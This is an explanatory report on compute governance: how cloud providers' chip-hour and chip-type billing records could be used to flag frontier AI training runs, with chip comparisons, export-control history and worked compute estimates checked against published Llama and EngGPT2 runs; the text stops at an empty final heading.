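# Using chip-hours and chip type to flag large AI training runs

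## What cloud providers record about AI chip use, and why it matters

To bill its customers, a company that rents out AI chips needs to know how many chips each customer held, of which type, and for how long. Since 2023, researchers who study AI regulation have proposed also using these records to identify customers who may be training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The provider or a government could then ask further questions without reading anyone's code or data. Whether this works depends on how much a person can infer from hours of use and chip type.

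### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple calculations in parallel. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Nvidia's chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens and AI researchers began using around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, typically one multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a whole job in total FLOP. The two are easy to confuse. As Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a regulator can use the total to measure how much work a customer has done over a period, and the speed to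 measure the customer's capacity at a given moment.

Large AI jobs need many chips working together. A node is a single computer in a data centre, often containing several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of nodes linked so they can share one task. During training, the cluster runs a large body of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The amount of computation depends on the number of weights, the volume of data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training algorithm. After this training, developers usually refine the model on smaller datasets. Running the finished model to produce outputs for users is called inference.

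Training is the most computation-heavy part of developing a model, but other work also fills clusters. Inference for a popular product can occupy many chips, and so can the experiments researchers run before committing to a design. Scientists and graphics studios sometimes rent the same hardware for work unrelated to AI.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, with the chips achieving 34% of their top speed. A US order, since revoked, required developers to report runs at that level. The run would use about 130 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip allocated to a customer for one hour, whether busy or idle.

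A developer also cannot make up for having few chips by training for much longer. Hardware and training methods improve so quickly that a very long run would do better to start later, on newer chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months. It also found that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, developers could increase computation only by using faster chips or more of them at once. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, already trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia says frontier training takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

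Most training runs are far smaller. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a modest language model, describes a main training phase that took roughly 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, using at most 512 chips over about 23 days. The 10²⁶-operation run that Heim and colleagues estimate would take about 550 times as many chip-hours. The difference in operations is larger, about 1,800 times by the two sources' own figures, largely because the A100 is an older and slower chip than the H100. Chip-hours alone would understate the difference by a factor of about three, which is why the proposals always pair them with the chip type.

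### What a provider can see

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses "compute provider" for any entity that gives others access to computing power and infrastructure. Most are cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which let customers run their own software on rented machines. Heim and colleagues' definition excludes companies that only sell access to a finished model, such as a chatbot. It includes firms that use their own chips in-house, because a developer could otherwise escape the scheme by calling its usage internal. This inclusion matters in practice because the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, and divide it among frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal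 work.

Heim and colleagues sorted the information that a provider might hold into five categories. The table gives their assessment of each.

| Category | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data | Hardware configuration requested, hours in use | Yes | "Highly difficult or impossible" |
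| Cluster measurements | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to monitor and maintain the service | In part, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in performance |
| Chip and node measurements | How busy the chip's cores are, how heavily the job uses its memory | Some do, and the tools exist | In part, again probably at a cost in performance |
| Code and data | Software, training data, training settings | No | Providers cannot normally inspect it, so there is nothing yet to check |

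Billing data is harder for a customer to manipulate than power or network data because the provider's own systems assign the nodes and record how long they are in use, and a customer can't get the chips any other way. Providers sell "on-demand" nodes by the second or the hour and "reserved" nodes by the day or the month, and both kinds of invoice depend on an accurate count. A customer can slow a job down to change its power draw, or route traffic oddly to confuse a network monitor, but neither reduces the hours billed.

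Still, the rating is a judgement rather than a test result. Heim and colleagues based their account on the published privacy policies of large and small providers and on industry conversations, including six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage. The rating also covers only tampering by customers. A provider could alter its own records to hide a customer's usage, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of the checks they propose rely to some degree on documents that the exporter or chip owner supplies and could falsify.

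Chip-hour counts are also limited by how well the provider knows its customers. Providers record chip-hours by account and attribute each account to whoever they believe the customer is. If one developer opens three accounts under three company names, each account's total will be correct, but none will show the developer's combined use, which is the figure a regulator wants. Every version of the proposal therefore pairs the chip-hour count with identity checks.

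The bottom row shows why such coarse figures are useful. Although providers own the machines that run customers' code, in practice they do not access customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. Some also sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware protections to keep the provider itself from seeing what the customer is processing. AI developers want this because their code, data and trained weights are their most valuable property.

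### Where the proposal came from

Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published their paper in October 2023. They started from a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud providers did not have to verify their customers' identities. Some members of Congress wanted to ban such rentals. Egan and Heim thought a ban would take business from US firms and push China towards its own suppliers. They also thought it would give up the control that renting allows, since a provider knows how much each customer is using and can cut off a rented chip at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after export.

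Egan and Heim instead proposed adapting the know-your-customer (KYC) rules used in banking, which require banks to identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would carry out such checks on any customer whose total computation passed a threshold. They wanted to set the threshold in operations because providers already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them.

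In the paper's appendix, Egan and Heim wrote that privacy and confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts prevent a provider from learning what a customer is doing at the level of the AI system. The provider can still see high-level figures, chiefly chip-hours and chip type. Egan and Heim called these figures "preliminary indicators prompting further checks", meaning that a high figure should lead the provider to ask the customer for an explanation and assurances. They did not claim that the figures identify a training run. In the body of the paper, they acknowledged that training and inference both need intensive computation and that a customer's stated plans can be hard to verify.

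A cloud provider will often know about a large job before it starts, because a customer who wants thousands of scarce chips in one well-connected cluster has to ask in advance, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team. The sums involved have grown a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing and infrastructure cost the AI developer Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A provider would not overlook a customer spending on anything like that scale.

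Later writers have mostly kept the idea and applied it in new settings. Heim and colleagues used the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used, and suggested that the identity checks the US government was then planning for foreign customers should also cover domestic developers of frontier models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the method to rule out large training runs. Under a treaty that limits such runs, data centre operators would account for enough of their chip-hours to show that none was taking place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rated provider metadata and billing records "currently deployable", but noted that each provider sees only its own customers and that no provider's records cover chips a developer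 keeps on its own premises.

Avellar and Grunewald are less enthusiastic. They propose using billing records and allocation logs to audit the total computation that a cloud company supplies to each customer, and they label the method novel, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive. They use "novel" for methods that export enforcement does not yet employ but could adopt with existing tools, so the label does not contradict Ansari. There is more disagreement about privacy. Egan and Heim held that the approach requires no privacy trade-off because the provider already has the usage figures. That argument is persuasive when the provider examines its own records, but weaker when the records go to an auditor or a government, as they would in the 2026 proposal. A rival or a foreign state could learn a lot about a company's plans from its monthly chip-hours.

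### From a bill to a possible risk

All these schemes rely on three inferences, each weaker than the one before. Chip-hours and chip type indicate how many operations a customer could have performed. A large number of operations means the customer may have carried out a large training run, and a large training run means the resulting model may be unusually capable and so may carry unusual risks.

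A provider can estimate how many operations a job performed by multiplying the chip-hours billed by the chip type's top speed and by utilisation, the share of that speed the job achieved. Utilisation is the main unknown. Avellar and Grunewald would let providers use a standard assumption where they cannot measure it.

Identifying a training run from the total number of operations is harder, because the customer decides how to use what Heim and colleagues call its "compute budget". The same chips over the same months could train one large model, train several small ones, or answer users' questions. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. (GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train.) A customer who rented the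 whole site for a month might have trained one model with 23 times GPT-4's computation, 23 models of GPT-4's size, or none, and the bill would be the same. The total is an upper bound on any single job, so it is much better for ruling out a large run than for confirming one. A customer whose account totals twice the computation for a frontier run might have completed one, but a customer whose account totals a tenth of that computation did not complete one with that provider.

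The last inference, that a large run produces a capable and possibly dangerous model, is well supported as a tendency. Sastry and colleagues note that the general performance of large models improves predictably as developers apply more computation, and Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities, with their risks, to appear first in the models that use the most. However, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year. Some dangerous systems were also never large. Egan and Heim cite specialised models, trained with modest resources, that had already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They left those models to other safeguards, arguing that a threshold low enough to catch all of them would burden the whole industry and make useful signals hard to find.

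## Choosing which chips and clusters to watch

A provider that wants to flag possible training runs first has to decide which chips' hours to count. Most of the machines a cloud company rents out are ordinary computers, and many of its AI chips are too slow, have too little memory or are too poorly connected for a frontier run. Chip type is a convenient filter because it determines these properties and already appears on the bill.

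It is difficult to decide which chips and clusters to watch. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) call the regulation of computing power "a blunt instrument". They want definitions that cover the hardware of concern and exclude the vast majority of computing, which nobody uses for industrial-scale AI. They also list as unsolved the question of how a chip's speed, memory and connections determine which AI jobs it suits.

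### What makes a chip suitable for training

Peak throughput, the most operations a chip can perform per second, sets a lower limit on how long a run takes. This peak depends on the number format. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply. Nvidia's specifications list its newest data-centre chip, the Rubin GPU, at 4 PFLOPS for 16 bits, 17.5 for 8 bits and 35 for 4 bits (one PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Makers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that many of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives the 16-bit speed of Amazon's Trainium3 as 0.67 PFLOPS without this assumption and 2.5 with it. The same chip could get very different ratings under a rule based on speed unless the rule specifies the number format and excludes sparse figures.

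Memory size determines how much of a model fits on each chip. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which would fill the memory of about seven Rubin chips. Training needs several times more room for the intermediate values that the chips use to adjust the weights. A developer can spread a model over many chips with small memories, but those chips spend more time exchanging data.

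Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its calculating units. Inference often depends heavily on it, because a language model must reread its weights for each new word or part of a word it produces. Training processes many examples at once, so it does more calculation per read. Huawei's Ascend 950 shows why a filter based on calculating speed alone can mislead. Epoch AI notes that the chip's two versions share the same compute die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives them the same peak speed. But the 950PR, for recommendation systems and the prompt-reading stage of inference, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT, for training and text generation, has 4 terabytes per second.

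The fourth property is the speed of the links to other chips. In a large run, the model and the data are split across the chips, which exchange results at every step. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle until the results arrive.

The table compares four chips on these properties, using 8-bit speeds without sparsity. The Google figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*. The Huawei figures come from Forrester's summary of the company's roadmap, which scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026. The last two columns describe the largest group of chips that each maker joins with its fastest links. AWS puts up to 144 Trainium3 chips in such a group, and Computer Weekly's *Huawei unveils interconnects to address large scale AI infrastructure bottlenecks* gives 8,192 for Huawei's Atlas 950 system. The combined speed is the number of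 chips multiplied by the speed of each.

| Chip | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (TB/s) | Chips in one tightly linked group | Combined speed of the group (PFLOPS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 288 GB | 19.2 | 3.0 | 72 | 1,260 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 4.6 | 192 GiB | 7.4 | 1.2 | 9,216 | 42,500 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 144 GiB | 4.9 | 2.6 | 144 | 360 |
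| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 144 GB | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8,192 | 8,200 |

Nvidia is far ahead in speed per chip, but the order changes when chips work in groups. A full Ironwood group is about as fast as 34 of Nvidia's Rubin racks combined. Huawei's system is as fast as six or seven of those racks, even though it uses by far the slowest chip in the table.

### From single chips to clusters

Because a frontier run needs thousands of chips working together, cluster size is a better indicator of a customer's intentions than chip type. Nvidia sells the same Rubin GPU in racks of 72 for large AI jobs and in modules of four, called NVL4, which it markets for scientific simulation and scientific AI. Two customers' bills might list the same chip type even though one uses a few modules to model the climate and the other uses hundreds of racks on one network.

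Google's older chips are an even clearer case. In 16-bit arithmetic, the TPU v6e is twice as fast as the TPU v5p, so a filter based on chip speed would rank the v6e higher. Yet Google recommends the v5p for training large foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks). Google connects up to 8,960 v5p chips in one group, called a pod, but only 256 v6e chips. A full v5p pod is therefore about 17 times as fast as a full v6e pod, and each v5p chip has about three times the memory of a v6e.

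Heim and colleagues suggest that the simplest way to guess what a customer is doing is to look at the hardware requested. They wrote that in 2024 a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on one high-bandwidth network was much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. The provider can check this as soon as the customer places an order. It can also tell from its network layout whether two machines could work on the same job. Egan and Heim had earlier proposed the type of cluster, how its GPUs connect and the chip-hours used as a starting point for checking customers' stated plans, since all three tend to differ with purpose.

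A rule still has to define "one network", and data centres have several. A Rubin GPU exchanges data with other GPUs in its rack at 3 terabytes per second, but with other racks at only 0.45. The gap is much wider for Google's Ironwood pods, where internal links are dozens of times faster than the ordinary data-centre network. If a rule counted only the fastest links, no Nvidia cluster would be larger than 72 chips, although a frontier run needs many racks working together. If it counted any connection, a whole data centre would be a single cluster. The US order of 2023 set a threshold between these extremes, counting machines joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second.

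Makers are also extending the outer network. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a Google network that can connect more than 134,000 new TPU 8t chips, and software that can spread one training job over more than a million chips in several clusters. The boundary of a cluster increasingly depends on how the customer's software divides the work rather than on cabling, and a provider can't tell from a bill how the work was divided.

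### Why the list can be short

Heim and colleagues propose that each provider first list the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, within set limits on cost and time. They expect these lists to be quite short, because providers tend to specialise in a few chip types and ways of arranging them.

Google Cloud's TPU documentation lists three TPU versions in five machine types, one of them mainly for testing. Heim and colleagues' figure for a run of 10²⁶ operations is 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Scaling by 16-bit speed gives a little over eight months for one full Ironwood pod, about three and a half years for a v5p pod and about sixty years for a v6e pod. If nine months is the longest run worth doing, as Epoch AI calculates, only the Ironwood pod could finish in time alone. A provider could then watch customers who hold most of an Ironwood pod, or several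 v5p pods on one network, and ignore everyone else for this purpose. These figures are rough and would change with a higher or lower target, but the configurations differ so much that modest errors would not change which ones to watch.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. A regulator who assessed their main products would cover most of the relevant hardware.

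### Export controls as a working definition

Governments have some experience defining advanced chips by performance. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met two conditions. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by the bits stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses a shorter number format. The second was a total link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a total link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

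Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's speed but had links of 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule didn't cover it. Reuel and colleagues cite it as an example of a loophole created by the technical specification, because the chip could still perform complex AI tasks and sold very well in China. In October 2023 the department dropped the link condition. It kept the score of 4,800 and added a second test for chips scoring 1,600 or more, based on the score per square millimetre of silicon. Without that test, a maker could have sold several small chips in place of one large one.

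The revised rule did not cover memory, and Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, with about half the permitted score but a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. That made it weak for training but good for inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The department added memory to its published criteria for China in January 2026, when it opened case-by-case review to chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

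Over a little more than three years, the US government removed link speed from its main test and later added memory bandwidth as a criterion. Each time, a chip that complied with the existing rule had proved more useful than the government intended. This is fairly strong evidence that no single property defines an advanced AI chip. It is also evidence that performance-based definitions are practical, since exporters have had to classify their products under them since 2022.

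Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales to gain by designing chips just below the export limit, whereas a cloud filter's flag only leads to questions, and few customers would pay for a worse chip to avoid them. But a filter loses its value sooner than an export limit does as hardware improves. By the same formula, the Ascend 950DT scores 8,000, Trainium3 about 20,000, Ironwood about 37,000 and Rubin 140,000. A line at 4,800, which in 2022 was just below the best chip on the market, is now below every chip in the table. That may suit a government that wants to keep all of them from a rival, but it would barely help a provider find the few customers who might be training a frontier model.

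### Where chip and cluster filters fail

The most obvious weakness is that the chips best suited to training are also good for other work. Google, for instance, recommends its Ironwood chip for both training massive models and inference. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell AI from graphics and scientific work by observing how the machines behave, and they would also ask customers to declare what they are doing. Graphics is becoming less of a problem at the top of the market because Nvidia has stripped its data-centre GPUs of many of the units needed to draw images, as Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) explain in *AWS Challenger*.

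During 2026 makers also began to separate training chips from inference chips, which could make chip type a better sign of training. Google's TPU 8t is for large-scale training, and its TPU 8i is mainly for serving finished models. The 8i has a third more memory and memory bandwidth than the 8t but about a fifth less peak speed, and Google connects at most 1,152 of them in a group, compared with 9,600 for the 8t. Amazon followed on 1 December with a version of Trainium3 for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra*).

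However, a provider would be unwise to drop the inference chips from its list. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both of Google's new chips support every stage of a model's life. Google also sells the 8i for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Generating those answers is inference, so developers can do a large part of this training on chips designed for serving, where a filter that watched only "training chips" would miss it.

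Customers can also use weaker chips in bulk. Reuel and colleagues call this "slicing" and list its effect on cost and efficiency as an open problem, along with how well developers can train across many small or distant clusters. Computer Weekly reported that Huawei's deputy chairman, Eric Xu, said the company wanted to meet long-term demand with large linked systems built using the manufacturing processes available in mainland China. Huawei's strategy of joining 8,192 slower chips suggests that the approach has some promise. But theoretical peak speed doesn't show how much of that speed a training run would achieve, and a company cut off from better chips may accept costs that a customer with a free choice would not.

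The natural remedy is to define a cluster by its combined performance and use chip type only to convert each chip into a common unit, such as a number of H100s. A customer with 8,000 slow chips would then count the same as one with a few hundred fast ones. This closes the gap for clusters, but the provider has to count chips that it could ignore under a short list.

Lists also age quickly. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes four new TPU systems in 2026, the company's most in any year. All four were still "coming soon" in November, seven months after Google announced the first two. AWS promises that Trainium4 will have nine times Trainium3's 16-bit speed. Even published figures for existing products change. Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gave an earlier Rubin specification, with memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second and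 link bandwidth of 3.6. Nvidia now gives 19.2 for memory and 3 for links.

Chip counts go out of date in the same way. One Rubin has the peak speed of about four H100s at 16 bits and nearly nine at 8 bits, so the run that Heim and colleagues sized at 60,000 H100s would fit on between 7,000 and 15,000 Rubins. Their signal of "tens of thousands" of chips was sensible in 2024 but would now miss that run. Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to review their scheme's threshold regularly, and the same review could cover the list of chips. A definition based on performance needs fewer corrections than a list of product names because it covers a new chip as soon as it goes on sale, though the export rules show that it still needs some.

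Custom chips are harder for outsiders to classify. A company that designs a chip for its own data centres has no customers who need a specification sheet, and the figures it publishes may not fit the rule. Gupta and Mugazambi's comparison of the TPU 8t and 8i gives peak speeds only at 4 bits, so nobody could use it to apply a limit set at 8 or 16 bits. A performance-based definition therefore works for these chips only if someone who knows their performance has to apply it. The company knows this because it has to plan its own workloads. A regulator could require it to classify its chips, much as exporters classify their goods, and to keep the measurements for inspection. The regulator would still depend on the honesty of a company that may itself be a frontier developer, unless it could test a chip independently.

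## Converting chip-hours into an estimate of training compute

Once a provider has settled which chips to watch, it can turn each customer's hours on them into a number of operations. The arithmetic fits on one line:

operations = sum over chip types of (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak throughput × utilisation)

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 100 hours and is billed for 100,000 chip-hours, or 360 million chip-seconds. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the customer cannot have performed more than 3.6 × 10²³ operations in that format. If the job ran at 40% of peak, it performed about 1.4 × 10²³. When a customer rents several types of chip, the provider repeats the calculation for each type and adds the results.

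The chip-hours come from the provider's billing system, and the peak throughput from the chip maker's specifications. Utilisation appears in neither, so the provider has to measure it or assume a value.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same calculation to AI developers, who must work out whether their models have passed the compute thresholds in EU law. Developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds in use, the peak speed per chip and the average utilisation. If the number of chips changed during the run, they can calculate each period separately and add the results. For a mixed set of chips, the guidelines suggest averaging the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. A cloud provider can get a better estimate by calculating each type separately, because the average is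 only right if every type ran for the same time at the same utilisation. Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, but that accuracy is hard to achieve from outside the company.

### Looking up the peak speed

Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, marked with an asterisk. According to a footnote in the Nvidia datasheet, this is the speed with sparsity, and the chip is half as fast without it. The estimate should therefore use the "dense" speed of 989 trillion, unless the provider knows that the customer's software exploits sparsity. Nvidia's benchmarking instructions use 989 trillion for 16-bit work and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit work. Since 1,979 trillion is both the sparse 16-bit speed and the dense 8-bit speed, someone who copied it from the wrong table for a dense 16-bit run would double the estimate.

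Nvidia also sells several versions of the H100. The fastest can perform 989 trillion dense operations per second, while the versions that plug into ordinary servers can perform about 836 and 757 trillion. A provider knows which version it installed, but an auditor whose invoice lists only "H100" might not. If the auditor assumed the fastest version and the customer used the slowest, the compute estimate would be 31% too high.

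The problem recurs with newer chips. Nvidia gives a 16-bit speed of 360 PFLOPS for its GB300 rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, or 5 PFLOPS per chip. This is a sparse figure. Lockwood's reference notes list Blackwell Ultra at 5 PFLOPS sparse and 2.5 PFLOPS dense. For Rubin, the next generation, Nvidia gives a dense figure of 4 PFLOPS per chip. Rubin's dense speed is therefore 1.6 times Blackwell Ultra's, even though Nvidia's figures make Rubin look slower.

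### Chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ operations

The table shows how many million chip-hours a customer would need to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. Reaching 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take a tenth as many. All the chip speeds are for dense operations.

| Chip | Number format | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | At 20% utilisation | At 40% | At 50% |
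| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.989 | 140 | 70 | 56 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.979 | 70 | 35 | 28 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 16-bit | 2.5 | 56 | 28 | 22 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 8-bit | 5 | 28 | 14 | 11 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4 | 35 | 17 | 14 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The highest figure in the table is nearly ninety times the lowest. At 40% of peak, a bill for 10 million chip-hours could represent a seventh of a 10²⁶-operation training run if the chips were H100s working at 16 bits, or two and a half such runs if they were Rubins working at 8 bits. A single rack of 72 Rubins running at 40% of its 8-bit peak would pass 10²⁵ operations in under eight months.

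A Rubin may not be able to sustain 40% of its 8-bit peak. Its 8-bit speed is almost nine times the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is less than six times as high, so it will tend to spend more of its time waiting for data. The bottom rows of the table therefore probably overstate the Rubin's performance in practice.

### What lowers utilisation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, says that chips usually achieve 20% to 60% of their peak performance when training language models. The main reasons it gives for the shortfall are that data can move through a chip's memory only so fast and that some calculations have to wait for the results of others.

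*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) shows how utilisation varies within one project. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, achieved 43% utilisation on 8,192 H100s. When Meta doubled the number of chips to 16,384, utilisation fell to 41% because each group of chips had a smaller batch of text to process. It fell to 38% in a later stage, when the model trained on passages about 16 times as long.

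Those percentages cover only the time when training was running. In one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, most often because of faulty GPUs or their memory. A failure in one chip can force the whole job to restart. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, but a cloud customer would be billed for the remaining hours too. To estimate compute from billed chip-hours, a provider therefore needs a lower percentage than the one engineers usually publish.

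Published percentages can also measure different things. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI hardware, gives the example of PaLM, a language model that Google trained on 6,144 TPUs. Hardware utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum operations that they actually performed, was 57.8%. Model utilisation, which counts only the operations that training the model strictly required, was 46.2%. Part of the gap came from recomputation, in which the chips discarded intermediate results to save memory and calculated them again when needed. The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, so model utilisation is closer to what EU law counts. Many monitoring dashboards show a third figure, the share of time a chip is busy doing anything, which can be near 100% while the other two are at 40%. In that case, a provider that used it in the formula would more than double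 the estimate.

The arithmetic is easy to get wrong, as Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 H100s for a run of 10²⁶ operations shows. Running for 90 days at 34% of a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, those chips would use 129.6 million chip-hours and perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Even the slowest H100s would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶. About 38,000 of the fastest H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, using 83 million chip-hours.

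A provider that copied the 60,000-chip figure would set its alarm threshold too high and miss a run that used two-thirds as many chips. The correction matters less for deciding which clusters to watch. With the corrected figure, a full pod of Google's Ironwood chips would finish the run in a little over five months instead of eight, and a v5p pod in a little over two years instead of three and a half. The Ironwood pod is still the only one of Google's three pods that could finish alone within nine months.

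### Checking the method against published runs

To find out how well the formula works, one needs a separate count of the operations in the same run. Erben and colleagues describe a way to get it from the model's design, which they call the parameter-based approach, as opposed to the hardware-based approach of counting chips and hours:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

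A token is the word or part of a word that a language model processes as one unit. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight. The total is about six operations per weight per token. By this rule, training Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

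The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the rule's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Nvidia's benchmarking example for the same model uses a figure that works out to about 9% more per token than the rule gives.

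Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, so the rule must count only the active weights. Nvidia's Rubin page includes a projection for a model of this kind with 10 trillion weights and 100 trillion training tokens. The training run would take 6 × 10²⁷ operations if every weight were active, but 3 × 10²⁶ if only one in twenty were. Someone who knew the total number of weights but not the active share could therefore misestimate the compute by a factor of twenty.

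Meta published the chip-hours for its three Llama 3.1 models, all trained on H100s. The table compares them with EngGPT2, the modest 2026 model trained on A100s, which have a dense 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. The operation counts for the two smaller Llama models assume that they trained on as much text as the 405-billion-weight model, which is about 15.6 trillion tokens based on that model's operation count.

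| Model | Chip | Published chip-hours (millions) | Operations counted separately | Utilisation this implies | Formula's answer at 40%, relative to the separate count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 30.84 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% | 1.2 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | H100 | 7.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 26% | 1.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 1.46 | 7.5 × 10²³ | 14% | 2.8 times |
| EngGPT2 | A100 | 0.235 | 5.6 × 10²² | 21% | 1.9 times |

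The formula works well for the largest model. A provider that assumed 40% would have estimated 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about 16% too high but within the Commission's margin for developers. The 35% is also consistent with Meta's own account. If the chips ran at about 41% for a little over 90% of the time, they would average about 37% over all the billed hours, which matches the more detailed count.

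Assuming 40% utilisation works less well for the smaller runs. For Llama 3.1 70B, it converts the chip-hours into 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, but the run probably took about two-thirds of that. This error would have mattered because the estimate is right at the EU's threshold. Meta's chip-hour totals may include some work after the main training run, which would make utilisation look lower than it was.

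The 40% assumption produced an overestimate in all four cases, though the estimate was closest for the largest run. It may have been closest there because a few percentage points of utilisation are worth millions of dollars in a run with 30 million chip-hours, so the developer has good reason to tune its software. A small team with a small budget may accept whatever speed it gets. But three of the four models come from one company, and the only recent one is tiny by frontier standards.

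Larger comparisons also rely on what developers choose to publish. Erben and colleagues plotted both kinds of estimate for 23 models from Epoch AI's database and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the two methods typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when a researcher has to guess some inputs.

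Frontier developers seldom publish training compute, let alone chip-hours. For example, the rough size of GPT-6 Astra's training cluster is public, but chip-hours can't be calculated from it without knowing how long the cluster ran. The evidence that the formula works is therefore strongest for open models from 2024 and weakest for the systems governments most want to know about.

### Training in 8 or 4 bits

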